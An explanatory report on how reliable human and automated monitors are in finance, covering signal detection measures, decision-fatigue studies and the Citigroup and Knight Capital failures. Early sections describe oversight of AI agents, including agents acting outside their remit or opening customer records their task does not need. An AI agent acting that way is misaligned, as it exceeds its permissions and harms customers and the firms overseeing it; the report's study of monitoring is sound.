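# Human and automated monitors of AI decisions in financial services: how reliable each is, and who should check whom

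## What a monitor does and how to measure its reliability

In financial services, a monitor is a person or system that checks another's decisions and can stop, correct or escalate them. For most of banking's history, people both made and checked the decisions, as when a supervisor checked a clerk's work or a credit committee reviewed a loan officer's decisions. Machines now make many of the decisions and do some of the checking.

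Financial firms decide whether to approve or decline credit applications, release or hold payments, and place or cancel trading orders. They also screen customers and transactions for signs of fraud or money laundering. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes varying degrees of automation in all of these areas. Several banks have models that approve or decline requests for credit cards and car loans. In trading, the Board found little evidence so far of generative AI working entirely by itself, although firms are exploring systems that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders.

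Some automated systems are easier to check than others. A rule-based system applies conditions that a person wrote down, such as "hold any transfer above this sum to a new payee", and a monitor can read the rule. Such systems involve no AI, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, still counts them as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A statistical model has no written conditions. Developers fit it to past cases, and it turns each new case into a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The more elaborate models, called machine learning, can combine hundreds of features, and then nobody can see at a glance why one applicant scored below another.

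A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, produces text such as a summary of a company's accounts or a draft of the case for a loan. A small change in the wording of a request can change the answer substantially. An AI agent usually combines a language model with tools so that it can plan and carry out a task. A monitor who reads only the final output may miss errors the agent made along the way. In one of the Board's worked examples, bad information from the language model could lead an agent to repeat a task, do things in the wrong order or act outside its remit, so the Board suggests that firms also check an agent's individual actions.

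### Who checks whom

Since either side can be a person or a machine, there are four pairings.

**A person checks a person.** In banking, the standard form is the maker-checker rule, which bars whoever starts a transaction from approving it. For example, one clerk enters a payment to a supplier, and a colleague compares it with the invoice before releasing it.

The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank where people check a machine's work. An AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, so most of those rules now rely on the analysts' approval.

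**A machine checks a person.** Some exchanges use AI to search trading data for market abuse, including abuse by human traders. Banks also use software to look for unusual access to internal systems by their employees.

A bank can use one system to read an AI agent's activity log and raise an alert when the agent opens customer records that its task does not require. The Board lists such access as a warning sign and accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring of agents.

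Real processes usually combine several pairings in sequence, each with its own error rate. In a money-laundering review, for example, software flags a customer's transfers, an analyst clears or escalates each alert, and a supervisor checks a sample of the analyst's work.

Firms often buy an automated system because they expect it to decide better than their staff. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome then become its overseers. Their checks can still be useful, because a person who is worse than the machine on average can notice particular mistakes that it makes, but the firm has to show that the checks work.

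It is also unclear how well practices for supervising staff apply to agents. The Board's June draft suggested adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final guidance of October 2026 dropped that advice and instead told firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text as adding that an agent's behaviour can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Tests done before such a change may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent behaves afterwards.

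When a person checks a machine, the timing of the check matters as much as who checks whom. With a **human-in-the-loop**, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The Board thinks this is suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. With a **human-on-the-loop**, the system acts by itself and a person steps in at intervals or in response to an alert. For example, a customer-service chatbot might handle routine questions alone and alert an employee when the customer sounds frustrated.

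Human-on-the-loop oversight is much cheaper, but it depends on the system to flag the cases that need human review. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, particularly if it has no mechanism for handing the case to a person. If the system makes a wrong decision with high confidence, it sends no alert, so a person who sees only the alerts cannot catch the error, however careful they are.

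Many arrangements for agents fall between the two. A firm might let an agent pay small invoices on its own and require a person's approval for any above a certain value. CNA reports that the Board asks for clear, risk-based triggers of this kind in its final guidance.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor can fail by letting a bad decision through or by stopping a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, accordingly treats monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from psychology for picking out a signal against a background of noise. The signal here is a wrong or suspicious decision, and four measures describe how the monitor deals with it:

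- The **hit rate** is the share of wrong or suspicious items that the monitor flags. The rest are its misses.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound items that the monitor wrongly flags.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are in fact wrong or suspicious.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact wrong or suspicious.

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong, a base rate of 1%. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks all 10,000.

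| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches 60 errors, misses 40 and raises 495 false alarms. Precision is 60 out of 555, or about 11%. That looks terrible for someone who misjudges only one sound decision in twenty, but there are 99 sound decisions for every wrong one, and 5% of a very large pile is more than 60% of a small one. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

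precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate. With no change in skill, the same reviewer's precision rises to about 57% when 10% of the decisions are wrong and falls to about 1% when only one in a thousand is wrong. A bank that compares the precision of its mortgage desk with that of its sanctions desk may learn only that errors are more common in one place than in the other.

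Accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. The reviewer in the example correctly classifies 60 wrong decisions and 9,405 sound ones, for an accuracy of just under 95%. A monitor that never flags anything misses every error but scores higher, at 99%, because it classifies all 9,900 sound decisions correctly.

Firms often publish a single flattering number, and readers need to know which of the four measures it is. The Financial Stability Board reports that a regional bank's model identified over 95% of the small business loans that later went bad, at least three months before the borrowers ran into difficulty. This is an impressive hit rate, but the Board does not give a false alarm rate. Without one, it is hard to interpret the bank's other claim, that over 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default. The bank presumably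 rescued some of them by rescheduling their debts, but others may never have been in danger.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate belong together because a monitor can raise the first by tolerating more of the second. Anyone can catch every error by flagging everything. Signal detection theory separates two things here: sensitivity, which is how well the monitor tells wrong items from sound ones, and the criterion, which is how much suspicion it takes before the monitor raises a flag. The usual measure of sensitivity is

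*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the reviewer in the example, *d′* is about 1.9. Now take a pair of figures from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models as overseers: a hit rate of 99% with a false alarm rate of 58%. Its *d′* comes to about 2.1, only slightly better. What differs is the criterion. On the bank's 10,000 decisions this second monitor would catch 99 of the 100 errors and would also stop 5,742 sound decisions. If the original reviewer wanted to catch 99 errors with no gain in skill, he or she would have to flag about two thirds of the sound decisions (assuming, as the standard model does, that sound and wrong items vary equally in how suspicious they look).

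The right criterion depends on the consequences of the mistakes. The reviewer in the example raises a little over nine flags for each error caught. That rate is worthwhile if the error is a fraudulent million-dollar transfer and each flag takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, but not if the typical error is a misfiled form and each flag blocks an honest customer's card.

A hit can also be luck, because a reviewer who distrusts everything will reject some bad loan files for reasons unrelated to what is wrong with them. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the criterion that the decision violated. If a credit officer rejects an application with a forged payslip because the applicant's business seems uninteresting, that is a hit, but it gives no reason to expect the officer to catch the next forgery.

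The same terms can also mean opposite things in different studies. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, treats correct AI advice as the signal. Its "hit rate" is the probability that a person accepts correct advice, and its "false alarm rate" is the probability that they accept incorrect advice, both measured only where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Under these definitions, a person who wrongly rejects 5% of correct advice and catches 60% of incorrect advice has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 40%.

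Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and often nobody does. A bank can follow up its 555 flags and find that 60 were justified, which gives the monitor's precision. The 40 misses remain undetected among the 9,445 decisions that passed, and a random sample of 500 of those would turn up about two. A lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. For text from a language model, there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with, and the Financial Stability Board suggests using subject experts as judges. One way around the problem is for a firm to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and see whether the monitor catches them.

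Counting how often a reviewer overrules the machine is easier, but it is weaker evidence of the reviewer's reliability. The Board advises firms to investigate when people approve all of an agent's recommendations unchanged. The reviewer may have stopped reading them, or may be a good reviewer whose agent made no mistakes that month.

Researchers and regulators have named several ways these checks go wrong. **Automation bias** means following a machine's output instead of one's own judgement, even when the output is wrong. For example, a reviewer opens a file, sees evidence against the machine's answer and accepts the answer anyway. **Automation complacency** means checking a machine less because it is usually right, as when a reviewer doesn't open the file.

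**Amplified bias** is a bias in data or people that a system enlarges or applies to every case it handles. It can reinforce itself, because skewed decisions become part of later data. **Confabulation**, which many sources call hallucination, is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that has no basis in its sources, such as a profit figure missing from the borrower's accounts.

### Reliability, authority and accountability

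A monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate describe its reliability. The phrase "human oversight" tends to blur the distinction between this reliability, the monitor's authority to intervene, and who is legally responsible for the result.

A monitor can be right about a decision but have no power to change it. According to the EDPS, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not alter how the regulator applied it. Other monitors have formal authority that they cannot freely use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Its advisers were entitled to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A low override rate in those offices would have been better evidence of the managers' policy than of the advisers'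 ability to spot mistakes.

In the reverse case, a person has plenty of power to intervene but little ability to tell when to use it. For example, a kill switch lets someone shut down a trading algorithm at once, but it doesn't help them recognise that the algorithm has gone wrong.

The Financial Stability Board calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Sterz and colleagues, as the EDPS summarises them, set similar conditions: overseers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Overseers' incentives and intentions are easy to overlook. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory have overruled them. But management's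 targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

Accountability does not depend on a monitor's reliability or authority. The Board holds that firms and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring, and the EDPS warns against using a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions. The law's demands on the reviewer vary by jurisdiction. *AI in UK Financial Services* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reiterated in October 2026 that firms using AI tools remain responsible for what happens to their customers. The regulator had also found firms that started using AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks emerged, staff at those firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions.

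## Fatigue and stress in credit officers and traders

A reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate are averages over many decisions, so they can hide changes within a day. The same person may judge a loan file differently at ten in the morning and at one in the afternoon. One explanation is **decision fatigue**, a drift towards the easiest or safest option after many decisions in a row. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which a person watching for rare signals detects fewer of them as time passes, because the decision-maker is busy throughout.

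In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) looked for this effect in the records of a large bank's commercial restructuring department, which handled requests for easier terms from companies struggling to keep up with their loan payments. Granting a request costs the bank some money compared with the original payment plan, but the bank loses far more if the borrower stops paying altogether. The credit officer has to judge which requests are worth granting.

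### A month of loan decisions

The bank's log for March 2016 held 95,041 records. An algorithm settled 64,950 straightforward requests by itself, and people decided the rest. They were not reviewing a machine's recommendations, so deference to algorithms did not affect the results. Removing cancelled requests and the work of 41 people who helped out occasionally left 26,501 decisions by the department's 30 full-time officers.

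The officers decided an average of 46 requests a day and approved about 40% of them. Baer and Schnall therefore treat refusal as the default. Refusals were also slightly quicker, averaging 11.2 minutes against 12.9 for approvals. A "refusal" could include a counter-offer, because the bank's system recorded the two the same way.

To separate the effect of the hour from everything else, the authors fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of approval:

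log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + loan attributes + officer + hour of decision

Here *p* is the probability of approval. The loan attributes include the amount, the company's size and credit rating, whether a payment was overdue, and the bank's forecast of whether the company would pay. The officer terms account for some officers being consistently stricter than others. The hour terms compare each part of the day with decisions made before 11:00. The term for the hour from 13:00 was −0.188, which multiplies the odds of approval by about 0.83. A typical request with a 36% chance of approval before 11:00 had a 32% chance in that hour.

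| Time of decision | Requests decided | Change in a typical request's chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | 5,755 | (baseline) |
| 11:00–11:59 | 3,629 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | 2,771 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | 2,064 | −4.2 |
| 14:00–14:59 | 2,654 | −2.3 |
| 15:00–15:59 | 3,231 | +0.2 |
| 16:00–16:59 | 3,030 | −0.8 |
| 17:00 or later | 3,367 | −3.8 |

Officers usually took lunch between 13:00 and 15:00. Approvals fell before lunch, recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again at the end of the day, as expected if officers tire and then rest. The effect is modest. At its worst, about one in 25 typical requests was rejected but would have been approved earlier in the day.

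A fall in approvals is only a problem if the refused requests should have been approved. Banks can check this by seeing who repays, whereas parole boards and surgeons rarely find out. Over the next 12 months, borrowers repaid the amounts due after 53% of approvals and 39% of refusals. Baer and Schnall estimated that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had judged all of them as they did before 11:00. About 230 of those 569 borrowers repaid despite being refused. A second regression, which predicted repayment from the loan's attributes and the officer's decision, implied that approval would have raised the chance of repayment by five to six percentage points on average. Across the 569 loans, that amounts to 32 more repaid loans and $509,023 for the month, over nine times an officer's average monthly salary.

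The cost estimate is much less reliable than the hourly pattern. It assumes that approved and refused borrowers with the same recorded attributes differ only in the officer's answer. But officers read whole files, and if they approved companies that looked healthier in ways the database missed, some of the apparent benefit of approval comes from the officers' good judgement. The calculation also adds up extra repayments without subtracting the concessions the bank would have made to the 230 borrowers who paid without one. Finally, $509,023 across 32 loans averages about $16,000 per loan, while the median balance in the sample was $3,570, so a minority of large loans must account for much of the total.

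A more basic problem with calling the midday refusals mistakes is that, in the repayment model, approval has the same positive effect on the odds of repayment for every loan at every hour. The refusals at 9:30 would therefore count as mistakes too. The study found that the officers' criterion, in the signal detection sense of how readily they approved requests, moved. It did not measure whether they became worse at telling good requests from bad ones. A tired officer who refuses more requests of both kinds turns away some sound borrowers but also stops some requests that the bank would have regretted granting.

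### Whether the mix of cases could explain it

Researchers did not randomly assign officers to be tired, so something else that changes over the day could produce the same pattern. The debate over this problem began with a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues, which reported that Israeli judges granted parole less often the longer they had gone without a break. Critics replied that the cases may not have come up in random order. They also argued that if favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last slots with quick refusals, even if hunger and fatigue do not affect any ruling.

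Baer and Schnall tested both possibilities. Officers could not choose their cases, because an electronic system assigned them in sequence. If riskier requests had arrived at midday, more of those loans should have gone unpaid, so they also added the hour of decision to the repayment model. They found no such pattern between 11:00 and 15:00. Adding the time spent on each case to the approval model hardly changed the midday dip in approvals.

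These are good checks, but they don't rule out the possibility that proposals differed by hour. The bank's system in effect assigned proposals to officers at random, but the study compares hours, not officers. If relationship managers tend to send in hastily prepared proposals late in the morning, every officer gets more of them at noon. The repayment check would detect this only if hasty paperwork also meant worse borrowers. The log also didn't record breaks, so the study could not show that the recovery followed an individual officer's lunch.

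Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, show that time of day can be a misleading measure of fatigue. They studied 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The share of calls with the top rating rose from 14.8% at around 08:00 to 19.3% at around 18:00. This could mean that nurses become more cautious as they tire, but the callers also change over the day, for instance when local clinics close, and the researchers place little weight on the pattern.

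For a cleaner test, the study compared nurses during the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on both shifts drew calls from the same pool of patients at the same time, in an essentially random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and handled four. A second test compared busy runs of calls just before and just after a break. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data on 231,076 calls, so they could not choose a definition of fatigue to fit the results.

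The hypothesis was that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and fall back more often on their own most common rating for that type of call. Neither happened to any notable degree. In all four tests, the data were over 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. The tired nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.20. Before breaks, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

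The nurse study is strong evidence against a large, general effect, but weaker evidence against a small one in a particular office. Andersson and colleagues designed their test to detect an odds ratio of about 1.5. Expressed in the same direction, the bank's midday effect was smaller, with an odds ratio of about 1.15 to 1.21 in favour of refusal, which is at or inside the upper edge of the range from the overlapping shifts. The nurses also used software that guided their questions, which may have made their judgements more consistent.

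The underlying psychology is also disputed. Decision fatigue grew out of *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. In 2015 Carter and colleagues concluded from a series of meta-analyses that self-control does not seem to work this way. Baer and Schnall acknowledge that short laboratory tasks have sometimes failed to produce the effect, and suggest that it appears only after hours of demanding work. That could explain the failed twenty-minute experiments, but not the results for nurses who were near the end of a shift.

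### Analysts who forecast all day and officers with too many files

The number of decisions a person has already made is a more direct measure of workload than the time of day. *Decision fatigue and heuristic analyst forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2019) used this measure to study stock market analysts, who follow several companies and often issue more than one earnings forecast in a day. Forecasts were less accurate the more the analyst had already issued that day. Later forecasts were also more likely to be close to the consensus of other analysts, to repeat the analyst's own previous figure or to be a round number.

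These shortcuts are a useful clue that a reviewer has stopped thinking, because a bank can see them in the reviewer's work, for example when afternoon comments repeat the morning's. Investors seem to have noticed too, since Hirshleifer and colleagues found that the stock market discounted for analysts' fatigue. The weak point in this evidence is again the order of the work, because analysts can often choose which company to do first. Someone who leaves the least interesting company until last will produce careless late forecasts without being tired. In *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Hirshleifer acknowledges that psychologists disagree about whether decision fatigue exists.

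Even a reviewer who is not tired can cut corners when there are too many files. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, examined 145,982 applications for personal and small business loans at one of China's largest banks in 2013 and 2014. The 92 loan officers at headquarters each decided a median of 19 applications per day. The application form was 10 to 20 pages long, the supporting documents could add hundreds more, and the median review took 18 minutes.

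The authors start from a simple model of what a sensible officer would do. If an applicant's probability of default is *p* and the interest rate is *r*, and the bank recovers nothing from a defaulter, each unit lent earns on average

(1 − *p*)*r* − *p*

The officer can see at a glance which group an applicant belongs to and roughly how often that group defaults. Learning more about the individual takes time and effort. The officer can approve at once, refuse at once, or read the file and then decide. Reading the file is worthwhile for groups with middling default rates, where the details could change the decision. As the officer gets busier and has less attention to spare, this middle range shrinks, and the officer immediately refuses more of the weak-looking applicants and immediately approves more of the strong-looking ones.

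To test this, Huang and colleagues sorted applicants by labels that officers could spot quickly. Two labels concerned social status (whether applicants worked in the public sector, and whether they were local residents or migrants). Four concerned economic status, such as owning a home or having an employer's certificate. From the least busy tenth of an officer's days to the busiest tenth, review time fell by 53% for applicants of low social status and by 38% for those of high social status. The low-status group's chance of approval fell by 8.1 percentage points, from an average of only 18%, while the high-status group's hardly changed.

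Officers who feel lazy might choose to rush through many files, so a heavy workload could be a result of careless review rather than its cause. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the workload set by the bank's assignment algorithm, which officers couldn't control. The gap between the groups remained, though approvals of low-status applicants fell by less, about 3.6 points, and approvals of high-status applicants rose by about 4.5 points. The researchers also used surges in applications from one province to see how officers treated applicants from other provinces, and found the gap there too.

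This is better evidence of cause than the bank study of fatigue offers, because an outside process changed the officers' workload. But the study has no data on which borrowers defaulted, so there is no way to tell how many of the hasty refusals were wrong or what they cost the bank. An officer with no time to read may be doing as well as anyone could, but the applicants still bear the consequences. Many of those refused had better credit characteristics than the typical high-status applicant who got a loan.

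Fatigue and overload are hard to tell apart by observation. Andersson and colleagues model fatigue as making information harder to process, and the Chinese study assumes much the same about busy days. In both cases, reviewers examine less information and rely more on what they already believed. If requests piled up before lunch at the first bank, its midday dip could reflect the backlog as well as fatigue. The distinction matters because a break does not help a reviewer who returns to the same backlog.

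### Stress and the appetite for risk

Traders and their supervisors have to make decisions while markets are moving against them. In fieldwork in the City of London, researchers found that traders' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 68% over eight days as markets became more volatile. *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues, 2014), by a team that included some of the same researchers, then tested whether the hormone itself changes how people take risks.

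The researchers gave 36 healthy volunteers capsules of either hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Most volunteers took both, with a gap between them, and a control group took only the placebo. The hydrocortisone raised cortisol by 69% over eight days, close to the rise in the traders. On the first and last days, the volunteers made choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, for real money.

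A single dose of cortisol had no significant effect on participants' appetite for risk, but eight days of raised cortisol made them more cautious. Their *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a gamble, fell from £25 to £14 for a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing. These figures match a curve in which a payoff of *x* pounds is worth *x*^*r* to a participant, so that the certainty equivalent is 100 × 0.5^(1/*r*). The estimate of *r* dropped from 0.50 to 0.35. Men, but not women, also began to give more weight to small probabilities.

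Results from other experiments conflict on whether stress hormones increase or reduce risk taking. Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) reported the effects named in their title, *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a review of drug studies, lists experiments in which people took more risk after receiving cortisol-type drugs, others in which nothing changed and one in which people took less. The length of exposure may explain some of the disagreement. Kandasamy and colleagues had predicted that a short rise in cortisol would either do nothing or encourage risk taking slightly, while a long one would discourage it. Their experiment had only 36 volunteers, so the result needs repeating before a bank bases a policy on it.

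The volunteers in the experiment also chose gambles for themselves and did not have to find errors in anyone else's decisions. A cautious choice between two lotteries is a preference with no right answer, so the results contain no hit rate or false alarm rate. At most, they suggest that weeks of market turmoil might shift a risk manager's criterion for approving trades towards refusal. They give no reason to think that the manager would get better or worse at spotting a bad trade.

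### Scheduling and second looks

In the restructuring department, the easy answer was no, so fatigue, if that was the cause, led to extra refusals. Where a reviewer can approve a machine's proposals with one click, the easy answer may be yes, and the same drift toward the easy answer would let more bad decisions through. None of these studies tested that case. To predict whether its reviewers will more often wrongly approve or wrongly refuse, a firm should first work out which answer takes them less effort.

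A bank should also check whether decision fatigue is affecting its own officers. Andersson and colleagues argue that general worries about decision fatigue should not drive policy without evidence from the organisation concerned. A bank with staggered shifts can copy their method with little effort by comparing two groups of officers who decide cases from the same queue in the same hour, one near the end of its shift and the other just starting. If the fresh officers approve noticeably more, the difference probably comes from the officers rather than the files.

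If tiredness is the cause, Baer and Schnall suggest short rest periods, and a manager could also move borderline decisions to the morning. If overload is the cause, the bank needs to spread the work more evenly across days. Huang and colleagues think the Chinese bank was probably making things worse by giving its officers uneven workloads.

A second review can catch some of the remaining errors, but only if the firm chooses carefully which cases to reopen. The restructuring department refused about 15,900 requests in the month, and by the study's estimate only 569 of them, or 3.6%, would have been approved before 11:00. Reopening all the refusals at 11 minutes each would take about 3,000 hours. The bank could reopen only those that its model scored as borderline and that were made during the hours when officers' judgment is weaker.

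The second reviewer should also be rested, and preferably should not see the first reviewer's answer. Two officers at the end of a long day may well be biased in the same direction. The same could be true of a whole trading floor in the second week of a market crisis, when every available colleague has been under the same stress.

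## Warnings and second checks that failed at Citigroup and Knight Capital

Citigroup's London trading arm and the American broker Knight Capital both lost money on errors that their own systems had already detected. Regulators investigated both cases and published what each person and system did, sometimes to the second. Large errors like these are therefore better documented than the effects of fatigue and overload, which cause small shifts across thousands of decisions and take a regression to find.

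### The $58 million order that became $444 billion

Most public knowledge of the Citigroup error comes from two documents titled *Final Notice* (2024), one from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the other from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to offset part of the bank's exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the trade directly into the desk's order system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a basket of 349 share orders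 worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected answer. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from **hard blocks**, limits that a trader cannot override. The other 646 came from **soft blocks**, which a trader can dismiss. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders. A final pop-up showed the value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

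| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejected (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system accepted for sale | 284 | $189bn |
| Trading system suspended during selling | 242 | $163bn |
| Exchanges executed before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

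Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares because the trader had picked an algorithm that splits orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Other employees had nearly 14 minutes to notice. The desk that normally watched the bank's own orders had handed over at 08:48, because of planned leave, to a desk that mostly looked after clients' orders. Within six seconds of the basket's arrival, the covering desk's monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the screen showed that they all came from one trader. The covering desk escalated none of the alerts. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out what was moving the market.

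A separate risk team was watching for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader eventually found the mistake. At 09:07 they opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, expecting to see a position of $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a fast-growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30.

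In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, this was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Why the hard blocks worked and the warnings didn't

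Citigroup's soft warnings detected more of the wrong orders than its hard blocks did, but they stopped none of them because they left the decision to the person who had just made the mistake. One soft warning triggered when an order exceeded 30% of the number of shares in that company traded on an average day. The FCA found that a hard block at 95% of the same measure, which Citigroup applied to some other orders, would have cancelled the entire basket. Every order must therefore have exceeded the 30% limit too, which gives the soft warnings a hit rate of 100%. The hard blocks that did apply caught only 58 of the 349 orders, or 17%, but those 58 were worth $248 billion, more than half of the basket's value.

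The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the orders began to reach the trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both pop-ups in 40 seconds at most. Reading all 711 warnings, 18 at a time, would have meant going through 40 screens. The most useful warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list. It did not give the total because the same failed price feed had left the system unable to find it.

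The design of the final pop-up is harder to blame, because the warning did show $196 billion. The trader may have dismissed it out of habit. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of warning during a smaller incident. That trader told the bank that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. If a warning is nearly always a false alarm, dismissing it is usually the right decision, and after a few hundred times people do it without thinking. Analysts who review money-laundering alerts face the same problem throughout the day.

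But this is one trader's remark about an earlier event. Neither regulator published figures on how often the pop-up was right, and Citigroup may not have had any. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether share traders in its European region had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including in the order system involved in the 2022 incident.

A hard block triggered by a false alarm stops a legitimate trade, and the trader cannot override it, so firms tend to set the limits high. Citigroup's limit in London for an order in a single stock was $2 billion. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be 12,000 times too large and still get through.

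A limit on the total value of a basket would have worked much better. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. This was about 70 times the value of the basket the trader meant to sell, so it would rarely interfere with normal business, yet the FCA concluded that it would have stopped the entire order. Typing a number into the wrong field produces errors large enough for even a generous limit to catch, but the same limit would not stop a trader from selling twice as much as intended. Citigroup added such a limit in London 11 days after the incident.

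People also loosen hard limits and forget about them. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15% to avoid too many false alarms. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the threshold for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

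The Prudential Regulation Authority gives two further examples from Citigroup. Over about a year, derivatives traders made some 985 changes to a limit in a price-quoting system, 31 of them increases, without knowing that the bank's policy required approval. In January 2021, a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the bank's systems generated more than a million orders in one share, at about 600 per second, and the stock exchange noticed before the bank did. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the check that would have sent it was off.

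With a hard block, people therefore make the judgement earlier and more calmly, when they choose and test the limit. A firm makes the same kind of choice when it decides how large a payment an AI agent may make without approval.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares in 2012. Its loss on 1 August of that year began with a software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the problem back almost a decade.

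Knight's order router took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and they did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order had been filled.

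In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and the switch still activated that old function on the missed server.

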